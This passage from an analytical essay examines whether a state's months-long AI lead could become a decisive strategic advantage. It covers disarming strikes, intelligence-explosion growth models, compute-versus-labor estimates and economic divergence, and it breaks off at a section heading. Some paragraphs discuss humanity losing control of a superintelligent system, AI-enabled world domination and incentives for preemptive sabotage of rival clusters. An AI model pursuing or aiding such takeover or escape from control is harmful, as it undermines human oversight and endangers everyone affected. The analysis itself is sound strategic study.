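# A State's Lead in AI as a Decisive Strategic Advantage, and the Role of Energy Supply

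## The claim and its terms

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority in technology and other means large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considered machines that far outperform people at almost every kind of thinking. People now also use the term in arguments about the United States and China, whose companies build the frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some company heads and American officials think a state only months ahead in AI could gain lasting dominance, because AI will soon do the research that improves AI. Others think that rivals would catch up, or that armies and economies adopt new technology too slowly for a few months to matter.

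According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance partly drove the Biden administration's export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Electricity became part of the dispute because large data centers need so much of it and China builds power plants much faster than the United States does.

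### Disarming, outproducing, making it last

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, took this phrase as the starting point of a 2025 essay on AI races. The definition concerns only ability, so a state could have the advantage and be too cautious or scrupulous to use it. The advantage required also depends on the era. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

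Being much stronger than everyone else is not enough to meet the definition. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which a far more powerful state failed to impose the government it wanted. He also describes advantages that would matter a great deal but still fall short, such as the ability to win a war against a rival alliance with heavy losses, or much more bargaining power. On a close reading, several proponents of the AI argument promise only a lesser advantage of this kind.

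People who use the term tend to have one of three things in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

One is disarming a rival, in which the state with better AI would destroy or disable the other side's forces, including its nuclear weapons, before they could be used in reply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, described how this might happen in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and cheap interceptors would stop any remaining missiles. Whether nuclear deterrence would fail is a question for military analysis.

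A state could also gain a decisive advantage by outproducing everyone else. Its economy would grow so fast that rivals became small by comparison, and the quantity of its output would give it military superiority. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible once robots build robot factories, a process often called an industrial explosion. The leader's starting size matters a lot here. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. A large state starts from a much bigger base. Christiano later agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

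The last is permanence, since a state that had disarmed or outgrown its rivals would still have to stay ahead of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual account, in which the leader uses its advantage to halt every other AI program, by threat or by force, and so removes the only thing that could overturn its position. On domestic control, Aschenbrenner adds that past dictatorships depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders, which a robotic police force programmed to obey could not do.

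These may not occur together. A state might outproduce the whole world and still face a rival's nuclear submarines. It might hack a rival's command systems and disable them for a week, but have no way to hold on to the result.

### A lead in months and a gap in capability

A *lead* is the calendar time between one side reaching a given AI capability and the other side reaching it. A *capability gap* is the difference between what the two sides' best systems can do on the same day. Treating them as one quantity causes much confusion.

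Suppose some useful AI ability doubles every twelve months on both sides, and one side is six months ahead. At any given time, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as able as the other side's. If the doubling time falls to one month for both, the same six-month lead makes the leader's systems 64 times as able.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo fell into this confusion himself and later wrote about the mistake. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that even a gradual AI transition could let one faction dominate. His later, improved version of the argument starts with a guess that for most of history a 30-year technological lead was not enough to conquer everyone else, but that during and after the industrial revolution it probably was. If AI speeds up progress by another factor of 10 to 100, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and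 leads of that length are common.

In his 2021 follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had assumed that a leader could keep its lead in years while everything accelerated. His correction uses a toy model in which each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the ideas it already has. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows, but its lead in time stays fixed. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, where the distance between them increases although the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries open to all, its lead in time shrinks dramatically. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of the world's progress the leader makes in-house and keeps to itself.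 Kokotajlo guessed that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough.

A lead that stays fixed can still be dangerous to the side that lacks it. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The first nine months bring it to the point where the AI contributes most of its own improvement, and progress in the last three is very fast. If a rival starts six months later, it will still be three months from the fast stage when the leader finishes. Unless somebody prevents it, the rival will reach strong superintelligence six months after the leader. A fixed lead therefore gives only a temporary advantage, and a state that wants a permanent one has to act before its rival catches up or find a way to lengthen its lead.

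### From electricity to capability

AI models run on specialised chips in data centers. Total computing capacity, or *compute*, depends on how much power reaches the chips and how many calculations each chip performs per unit of energy. Aschenbrenner supposes, for illustration, that Chinese-made chips do half as much work per watt as American ones. China would then need about twice the electricity for the same compute, along with more chips networked together. Cheap and plentiful power can therefore make up for mediocre chips, but not for a shortage of them. The scarcer input limits compute, so a site with 200,000 chips and enough power for a million computes no more than a smaller site with the same 200,000 chips and just enough power to run them.

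Companies spend compute on three activities. One is training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data until the model performs well. Results improve smoothly as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with invented figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

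They also run experiments, the trial versions and failed attempts that lead to better methods. These can cost far more than the finished product. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), contrasts the roughly $6 million training cost that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for one model with the value of the 50,000 advanced chips it reportedly owned, about $1 billion. On this account, a frontier company uses most of its hardware to find out what to train.

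Finally, they run the finished models for users, which engineers call inference. When a model can do a job from start to finish, each running copy is in effect a worker. A country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model to write software, plan logistics or look for flaws in a rival's computer networks.

Better algorithms reduce the need for all of this. An idea that doubles efficiency gives the $10 million result for $5 million, and Amodei guessed in early 2025 that such ideas together cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. A secret method can therefore substitute for additional power generation. A state whose algorithms were ten times as efficient as a rival's could match the rival's model with a tenth of the computing, but it would lose that advantage as soon as the rival stole the method.

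An *intelligence explosion* is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In rough outline, the present version begins when a company's models become good enough to do its researchers' work. The company runs many thousands of copies, which design and test improvements day and night. The improved model is a better researcher than the last, and the cycle repeats faster, as long as the models' research ability keeps up with any increase in the difficulty of finding improvements.

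The role of electricity depends on the kind of explosion. If better algorithms, data and code are enough, progress can be rapid on chips a country already owns and powers, and new power plants would come too late to matter. If each round of the cycle needs bigger experiments, the supply of chips and power determines the pace of progress. Energy would matter most in an industrial explosion of robots and factories, since everything the factories do takes power.

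### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of the claim. He writes that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence "would mean complete dominance", and he compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. His most quoted line is that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but people who repeat it often drop his condition that there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman within a few months. The first superhuman systems might then give a decisive advantage even before they were widely deployed, for instance by hacking an opponent's military and shutting it down.

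He is also the one who treats electricity as central. He writes that the binding constraint on the largest training clusters will be industrial mobilisation more than chips, and perhaps above all the 100 gigawatts of power needed for a trillion-dollar cluster. Running continuously, that cluster would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year. He considers Chinese chips good enough for the purpose. By his figures, making the chip, with its memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price that the American company Nvidia charges, and chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore add less than a quarter to the cost of the data center. He admits that it is an open question how many such chips China can make.

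Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead, but his argument may favor China. If power is what limits the largest clusters, the country that builds power fastest has the better prospects. He reports that China built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American projects were stuck in environmental review, and he says China could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. For the United States, he recommended strict security at the laboratories and, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the EA Forum, natural gas for power. Transformer adds that he later started a hedge fund, with a reported $1.5 billion or more, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. His investments don't affect whether the argument is sound, but readers may want to know about them.

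Amodei is much more guarded. He wrote that making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that American companies would certainly have them. If China could get them too, the world would be bipolar. If export controls stopped China from getting them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. He called it "unclear" whether that would last, but he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help make smarter AI.

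In his bipolar case, Amodei argued that China might pull ahead overall even at parity in AI, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. He evidently does not believe that having the best model is enough to decide which state leads.

The most recent of the three statements is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It put American models "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones and argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months was attainable by 2028. Washington would have to close the gaps through which Chinese companies obtain American chips, and stop *distillation*, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. According to the paper, the lead would hold because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage": more compute allows more experiments, experiments lead to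 better algorithms, and models that do research themselves speed up the cycle.

Yet Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes "an ongoing contest for advantage". It accepts that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it put them to use faster across its economy and security services. The benefits it promises from a large lead are deterrence, bargaining power and time to set international rules, which fall short of world domination in Bostrom's sense. Anthropic made a stronger claim in an earlier pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from press reports. It said that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back, so its forecasts about them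 come from an interested party.

The proponents disagree about energy. Aschenbrenner expected power to be the limiting factor and chip supply to be manageable. Two years later, Anthropic listed "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths but argued that it does not help enough, because China lacks the chips to use it.

### The argument as premises

The whole case for a decisive advantage needs all of the following.

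1. A lead exists: one side reaches an important AI capability some months before anyone else.
2. AI research accelerates, because AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI.
3. The capability gap then widens, even if the lead in months does not.
4. Rivals cannot copy or catch up in time, whether by theft, distillation, hiring, reading what the leader publishes or finding the same ideas themselves.
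5. The gap converts into military or economic power while it is still large. Anthropic expects a state to field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years".
6. Rivals do not stop the leader first, through sabotage, military attack or an opposing coalition.
7. Energy and chips sustain the effort for as long as it takes.

An argument with many steps can fail even when every step looks likely. If, for illustration, each of the seven premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them were true would be about 21%. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. For example, a state could gain a strong bargaining position from a lead that it later lost.

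Some of the premises are also in tension with each other. A company that keeps its best models secret makes them harder to copy but gives up revenue that would pay for chips and power. The faster research accelerates, the more reason a frightened rival has to strike early. Aschenbrenner expects "a big incentive" to disable the other side's computing clusters before that side turns its advantage in AI into physical capabilities.

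Proponents also assume, usually without saying so, that the owner of a superintelligent system can control it. Amadori and colleagues point out that the system gives its owner no advantage otherwise. In their view, this assumption separates people who expect one state to dominate from those who expect humanity as a whole to lose control.

The tests in the list are the same for an American lead, a Chinese lead or an alliance's lead, and they don't favour the side that is ahead today. Aschenbrenner himself worried that China, with a stolen copy of an automated researcher and less caution, might get through the intelligence explosion faster than the country that built the researcher. Mateusz rightly separates whether dominance by any of them would be good from whether it is possible.

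### What sceptics deny

Few sceptics deny that AI is important. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, says in *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025) that he doubts "only" the decisive strategic advantage. He puts China behind the United States "but not by years", and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. He argues that America would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is decisive at once. Sam Roggeveen also compares AI to the bomb in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He says that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. He argues that the word "race" fits only if AI turns out to be a weapon that eclipses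 nuclear arms, or if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

Other objections address different steps in the argument. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay summarises a view that people often associate with Christiano: sudden jumps in technology are very rare, progress spreads through trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is in front. Christiano himself commented in the reading group that, short of very rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, questions a strategy built on the belief that whoever crosses the line first wins permanently. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention superintelligence and that Chinese officials speak of AI, like electricity or the steam engine, as something to spread through every industry. That is evidence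 about what Beijing wants, but it leaves open what a country that did want dominance could achieve.

Wang's last objection is about energy. He thinks the United States should build more generating capacity and revive its manufacturing, because China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck".

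## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

The case for a decisive advantage depends on AI research speeding up once AI systems do it, and on this speed-up widening the leader's capability gap. People who study AI model the speed-up with a standard equation from economics, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research in whole economies. Adding a second country to the equation shows when a lead of a few months becomes a large gap, and how long the gap lasts.

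### The equation

S measures the quality of AI software. When S doubles, a company can train or run an equally capable model with half the compute. How fast researchers raise S depends on two numbers, λ (lambda) and β (beta). λ measures how much output grows when more researchers are added. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the output, and if it is below 1, output less than doubles because people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S rises.

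In Jones's equation, the growth rate of S is proportional to E^λ / S^β, where E is the amount of research effort. With human researchers, E rises only as fast as companies hire. If hiring stops, the denominator, S^β, keeps growing and progress slows. Other fields have followed this pattern. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed far more research labor to maintain the same pace of progress.

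Full automation changes where E comes from. The research staff becomes the number of AI copies that a company's chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a day's worth of a human researcher's work. That makes the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, so E now rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives:

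growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

The constant k covers everything that stays fixed, including the number of chips. The later growth of S depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of S takes a year.

| λ | β | r | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
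| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

When r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated researchers multiply, and progress slows. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, so the formula makes S infinite on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The infinity means only that something outside the model must take over before then. He also notes that when S is defined as efficiency, its growth represents an increase in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

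If two countries follow the same path a fixed time apart, r also determines how the ratio between their software levels changes. The ratio grows when r is above 1, stays constant when r is 1, and falls when r is below 1. In the last case, the two countries' software eventually becomes almost equal, even though the laggard remains just as far behind in time.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, and output by existing estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues list the 90% credible intervals, which are very wide. The interval for language models is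 1.07 to 3.21, the only one entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Language models owe a good deal to work in other fields, which a count of language papers misses. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, not a yearly series.

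The paper also uses a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. In continuous yearly rates, software efficiency grew by about 1.1, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. Compute took about two thirds of the research budget. Dividing the growth of output by the growth of inputs, weighted by their budget shares, gives an r just under the threshold of 1. The evidence for r above 1 therefore comes mainly from counting papers.

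Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of S therefore raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from recent estimates that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would run more than ten times as fast as today. This holds only if AI does all the research, r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

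Nine doublings mean a 500-fold gain in efficiency on the same chips, and nobody knows whether that large a gain is possible. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and explain that they cannot determine λ and β separately from their data, though they hope the ratio is sound. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same and λ is 1, the usual theoretical maximum, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months and needs a roughly 4,000-fold gain in efficiency.

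Other errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden account for the uncertainty by simulating many possible cases with compute held constant. They estimate a roughly 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within a single year, and a roughly 20% chance of at least ten years. They trust the rough range but not the exact figures. In their view, a pace three times today's is easily possible and ten times is conceivable, but thirty times, averaged over a year, would take a major paradigm shift.

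These numbers all apply after AI has taken over the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over a gain of 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

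*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold as a tipping point of the whole research system, at which an improvement adds more research productivity than rising difficulty takes away. This threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

The country with the best models could therefore still be below it if its companies lack the chips or the research organization to use those models.

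### Two countries, six months apart

Suppose again that two countries are six months apart and their software doubles once a year, so the leader is 1.4 times ahead. The leader then automates AI research, and its software doubles every month for six months until it reaches a ceiling and progress stops. The laggard goes through the same stages six months later.

| Months since the leader automated research | Leader's software | Laggard's software | Ratio |
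|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.84 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 9 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The leader is more than ten times ahead for about five and a half months. A year after the explosion starts, it has no advantage left unless it has used its lead to gain something more lasting. A longer explosion prolongs the lead. If the monthly doublings went on for a year, the leader would stay 64 times ahead for six months before its lead began to shrink.

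If r is above 1, the ratio between the quality of the leader's software and the rival's keeps growing for as long as the acceleration lasts. On the figures Chan and colleagues use, a rival six months behind starts with software 2.5 times worse. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, the rival's software is about 50 times worse, even though it is still six months behind. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

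The comparison so far assumes that both countries have the same compute. In Ord's version of the equation, the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, because compute determines how many AI researchers a country can run. If λ is 1, a laggard with half the leader's compute needs twelve months for the six doublings that the leader completed in six months. It starts six months late and finishes twelve months late, so the lead in months grows too. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would finish five years late.

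A lower λ helps the country with fewer chips, because the leader's extra researchers interfere more with each other's work. At λ = 0.5, a country with half the leader's compute finishes eight and a half months late instead of twelve.

### Training time, stubborn tasks and data

In the equation, every improvement feeds back at once, but in practice a company must first train the next model, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of each cycle the *generation time*. He proves that software can improve without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large each improvement is. He thinks this very unlikely, and finds it more plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into a fast but steady rate once generations could get no shorter, and then level off.

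In a race between states, the minimum time needed to produce each generation of AI matters more than the infinite growth that some models predict. If each generation takes three months, a six-month lead amounts to two generations, and the leader's software can be 64 times better than its rival's only if each generation is eight times better than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so these steps could get shorter. Companies can also improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues accept both points but say it is unclear how much either can help. Long training runs therefore seem to limit the speed of progress without ruling out acceleration.

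Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could reduce an explosion to a short spurt. Suppose that building a model takes two processes that require equal work, and AI eliminates the work in one of them. The whole job becomes only twice as efficient until AI improves the other process too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks. The equation with a single S merges the two, but even a million extra copies of an AI don't help with a task that none of them can do. For the same reason, a few fast generations are weak evidence that later ones will be fast, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also cautions.

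The usual answer is that the set of automated tasks keeps growing. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will remain unautomated or how much they will matter.

Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. AI research has many tasks of this kind, but biology has fewer because the check is often a slow and expensive experiment.

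The acceleration could be limited to some fields, which matters for whether a state gains a decisive advantage. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than one in every field. A country might then advance quickly in software and mathematics, which could include finding flaws in a rival's networks, while its robots and weapons factories improved at about the same pace as before.

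In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill judge that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI researchers are still divided on the question, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Whether research labor can replace compute

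The objection most relevant to energy is that millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have to wait their turn to test ideas. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. But a clever researcher can choose better experiments, or run small ones and extrapolate.

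Compute and research labor may be *substitutes*, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or *complements*, like trucks and drivers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this as the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies if compute stays fixed:

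- If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and an explosion needs only r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, fixed compute drags on progress without stopping it. When compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, r has to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, they are complements. An explosion then happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

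Even the middle case changes the conclusion drawn from the paper counts. Ho and Whitfill note that it cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, which brings all the central estimates below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, headcount, compute use and compute prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google DeepMind between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

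Another estimate uses near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. This gives a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both results come from the same purchases. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from staff to computing. If they were buying calculations, they spent more on computing as each calculation got cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for staff. But models grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. If the companies were buying those experiments, they spent more on them despite the rising price, which suggests they could not do without them.

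Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The basic version has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it did. The other version has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which must account for some of the very close fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a quite different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with experiments taking 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%.

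Even if AI labor and compute are complements, the maximum speedup may be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers a mild case, with a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30 times before a lack of compute stopped further gains. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weight on both inputs, the same formula allows only a doubling. Davidson later accepted a commenter's argument that the simple version of this bottleneck is probably weaker still, because the ratio of labor to compute has varied enormously in the past without either becoming a hard limit. He thought the argument had less force against the version based on near-frontier experiments.

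How much electricity can do for a country depends largely on whether compute and labor are complements. If they are, the side with more chips, and the power to run them, pulls ahead at every stage. Better algorithms do not remove this constraint for the other side, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion. A country with half the compute could maintain its number of frontier-sized experiments only by training smaller models.

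If they are substitutes, better software can more than make up for a shortage of power. A country with half its rival's compute but software four times as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Power still helps, because the chips that run them need electricity, but an earlier start or a stolen algorithm could help more than a new power station.

An intelligence explosion that takes 17 months would end before most new power plants and chip factories were finished, so each country would have to rely on the compute it already had running or nearly built. If a shortage of experiments slows the process to five or ten years, construction that begins at the start can still affect the result. The country that builds power quickly therefore gains most from a slow explosion, provided it can also get the chips.

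### Gradual takeoff and successive levels

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 argument requires AI to make technology advance much faster than before, and one side to keep its lead while that happens, even if the transition takes years. It does not require r to be above 1. By his rule of thumb, the lead has to be worth about 30 years of progress at the old pace.

For a six-month lead to meet Kokotajlo's standard of thirty years of progress at today's pace, progress would have to accelerate sixtyfold. Davidson and Houlden's model doesn't reach even half that acceleration without a change of paradigm. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years, which would be a serious military advantage but well short of thirty. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo had technology in general in mind and the model covers only AI. Still, it suggests that a gradual takeoff favors a state that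 is years ahead much more than one that is months ahead. Kokotajlo's later correction further weakens the case that a short lead is enough, because the lead in time stays fixed at best and shrinks when ideas leak.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), by contrast, argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI progress may be more continuous than people who want to race seem to assume. They picture AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone just one level behind. But a state might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and the rival keeps advancing too.

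Whether laggards get that time depends on how many levels the lead spans. If each level is a doubling of software quality, a six-month lead spans fifteen levels only if quality doubles every twelve days. That pace is extreme but not absurd, since a doubling takes about two weeks at the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Six months at that rate would cover thirteen levels, but the leader could sustain it only if software had room for another 10,000-fold improvement. The argument against a six-month lead is therefore strong if the transition is gradual but much weaker if it is rapid.

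Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list ways for a laggard to catch up. It could use distillation or steal the leader's model, and they think AI companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing it. In the two-country example, a theft in month six would immediately bring the ratio from 64 down to 1. After that, the two countries would differ only in compute and in the skill to use it, so a country with plenty of powered chips would gain far more from the theft than one without.

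They discuss the intelligence explosion as an objection to their view. Their main answer is that rapid, careless development makes it more likely that nobody stays in control of the leading system, in which case no state has the advantage. This gives a government a reason not to want an explosion, but it doesn't address how large the gap between the leading state and its rivals would be.

Sabotage is a more direct threat to the leader. In the example, the leader's software is ten times better a little over three months after it automates research. A rival that waited for clear evidence of an explosion would have to notice it, decide what to do and act within those three months. A government that feared being left behind would therefore have a reason to strike before it had clear evidence.

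## Economic models of one country outgrowing the rest

A software lead can disappear in months, but a state that used those months to build factories and power plants would still own them after its rivals' software caught up. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, one of the two researchers who simulated a software explosion, asked whether one country's share of world output could rise until everyone else's was negligible. He thought this would be a decisive strategic advantage, and that the country could gain it without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. He set aside possible military responses and called his conclusions tentative.

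### Why the larger economy pulls away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative size, so an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large.

Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. A country cannot manufacture more human workers, but it can manufacture robots and chips. These produce more output, which pays for more robots and chips, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic formula:

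Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant. Under this formula, the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 30 and 20, and neither trades with the other or copies from it. If each economy's growth rate is k times its output, and k is 0.001, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

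| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 | 98% |

By year 30, the larger economy is growing at 30% a year and the smaller one at 5%. The formula breaks down soon after year 33, when it makes the larger economy infinite. The smaller economy follows the same curve, always about 17 years behind, but the gap in size keeps growing, as it does with software when r is above 1.

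The value of k affects only the timescale. If AI made k ten times larger, the same ratios would appear in a little over three years instead of 33. But growth does have to become very fast. Davidson calculates that a country with a 50% larger economy is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

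The formula has no term for an AI lead, and the country with the larger economy wins. An AI lead helps only if it lets a country start the fast growth earlier or raise its share of world output before others start.

### Trade, self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

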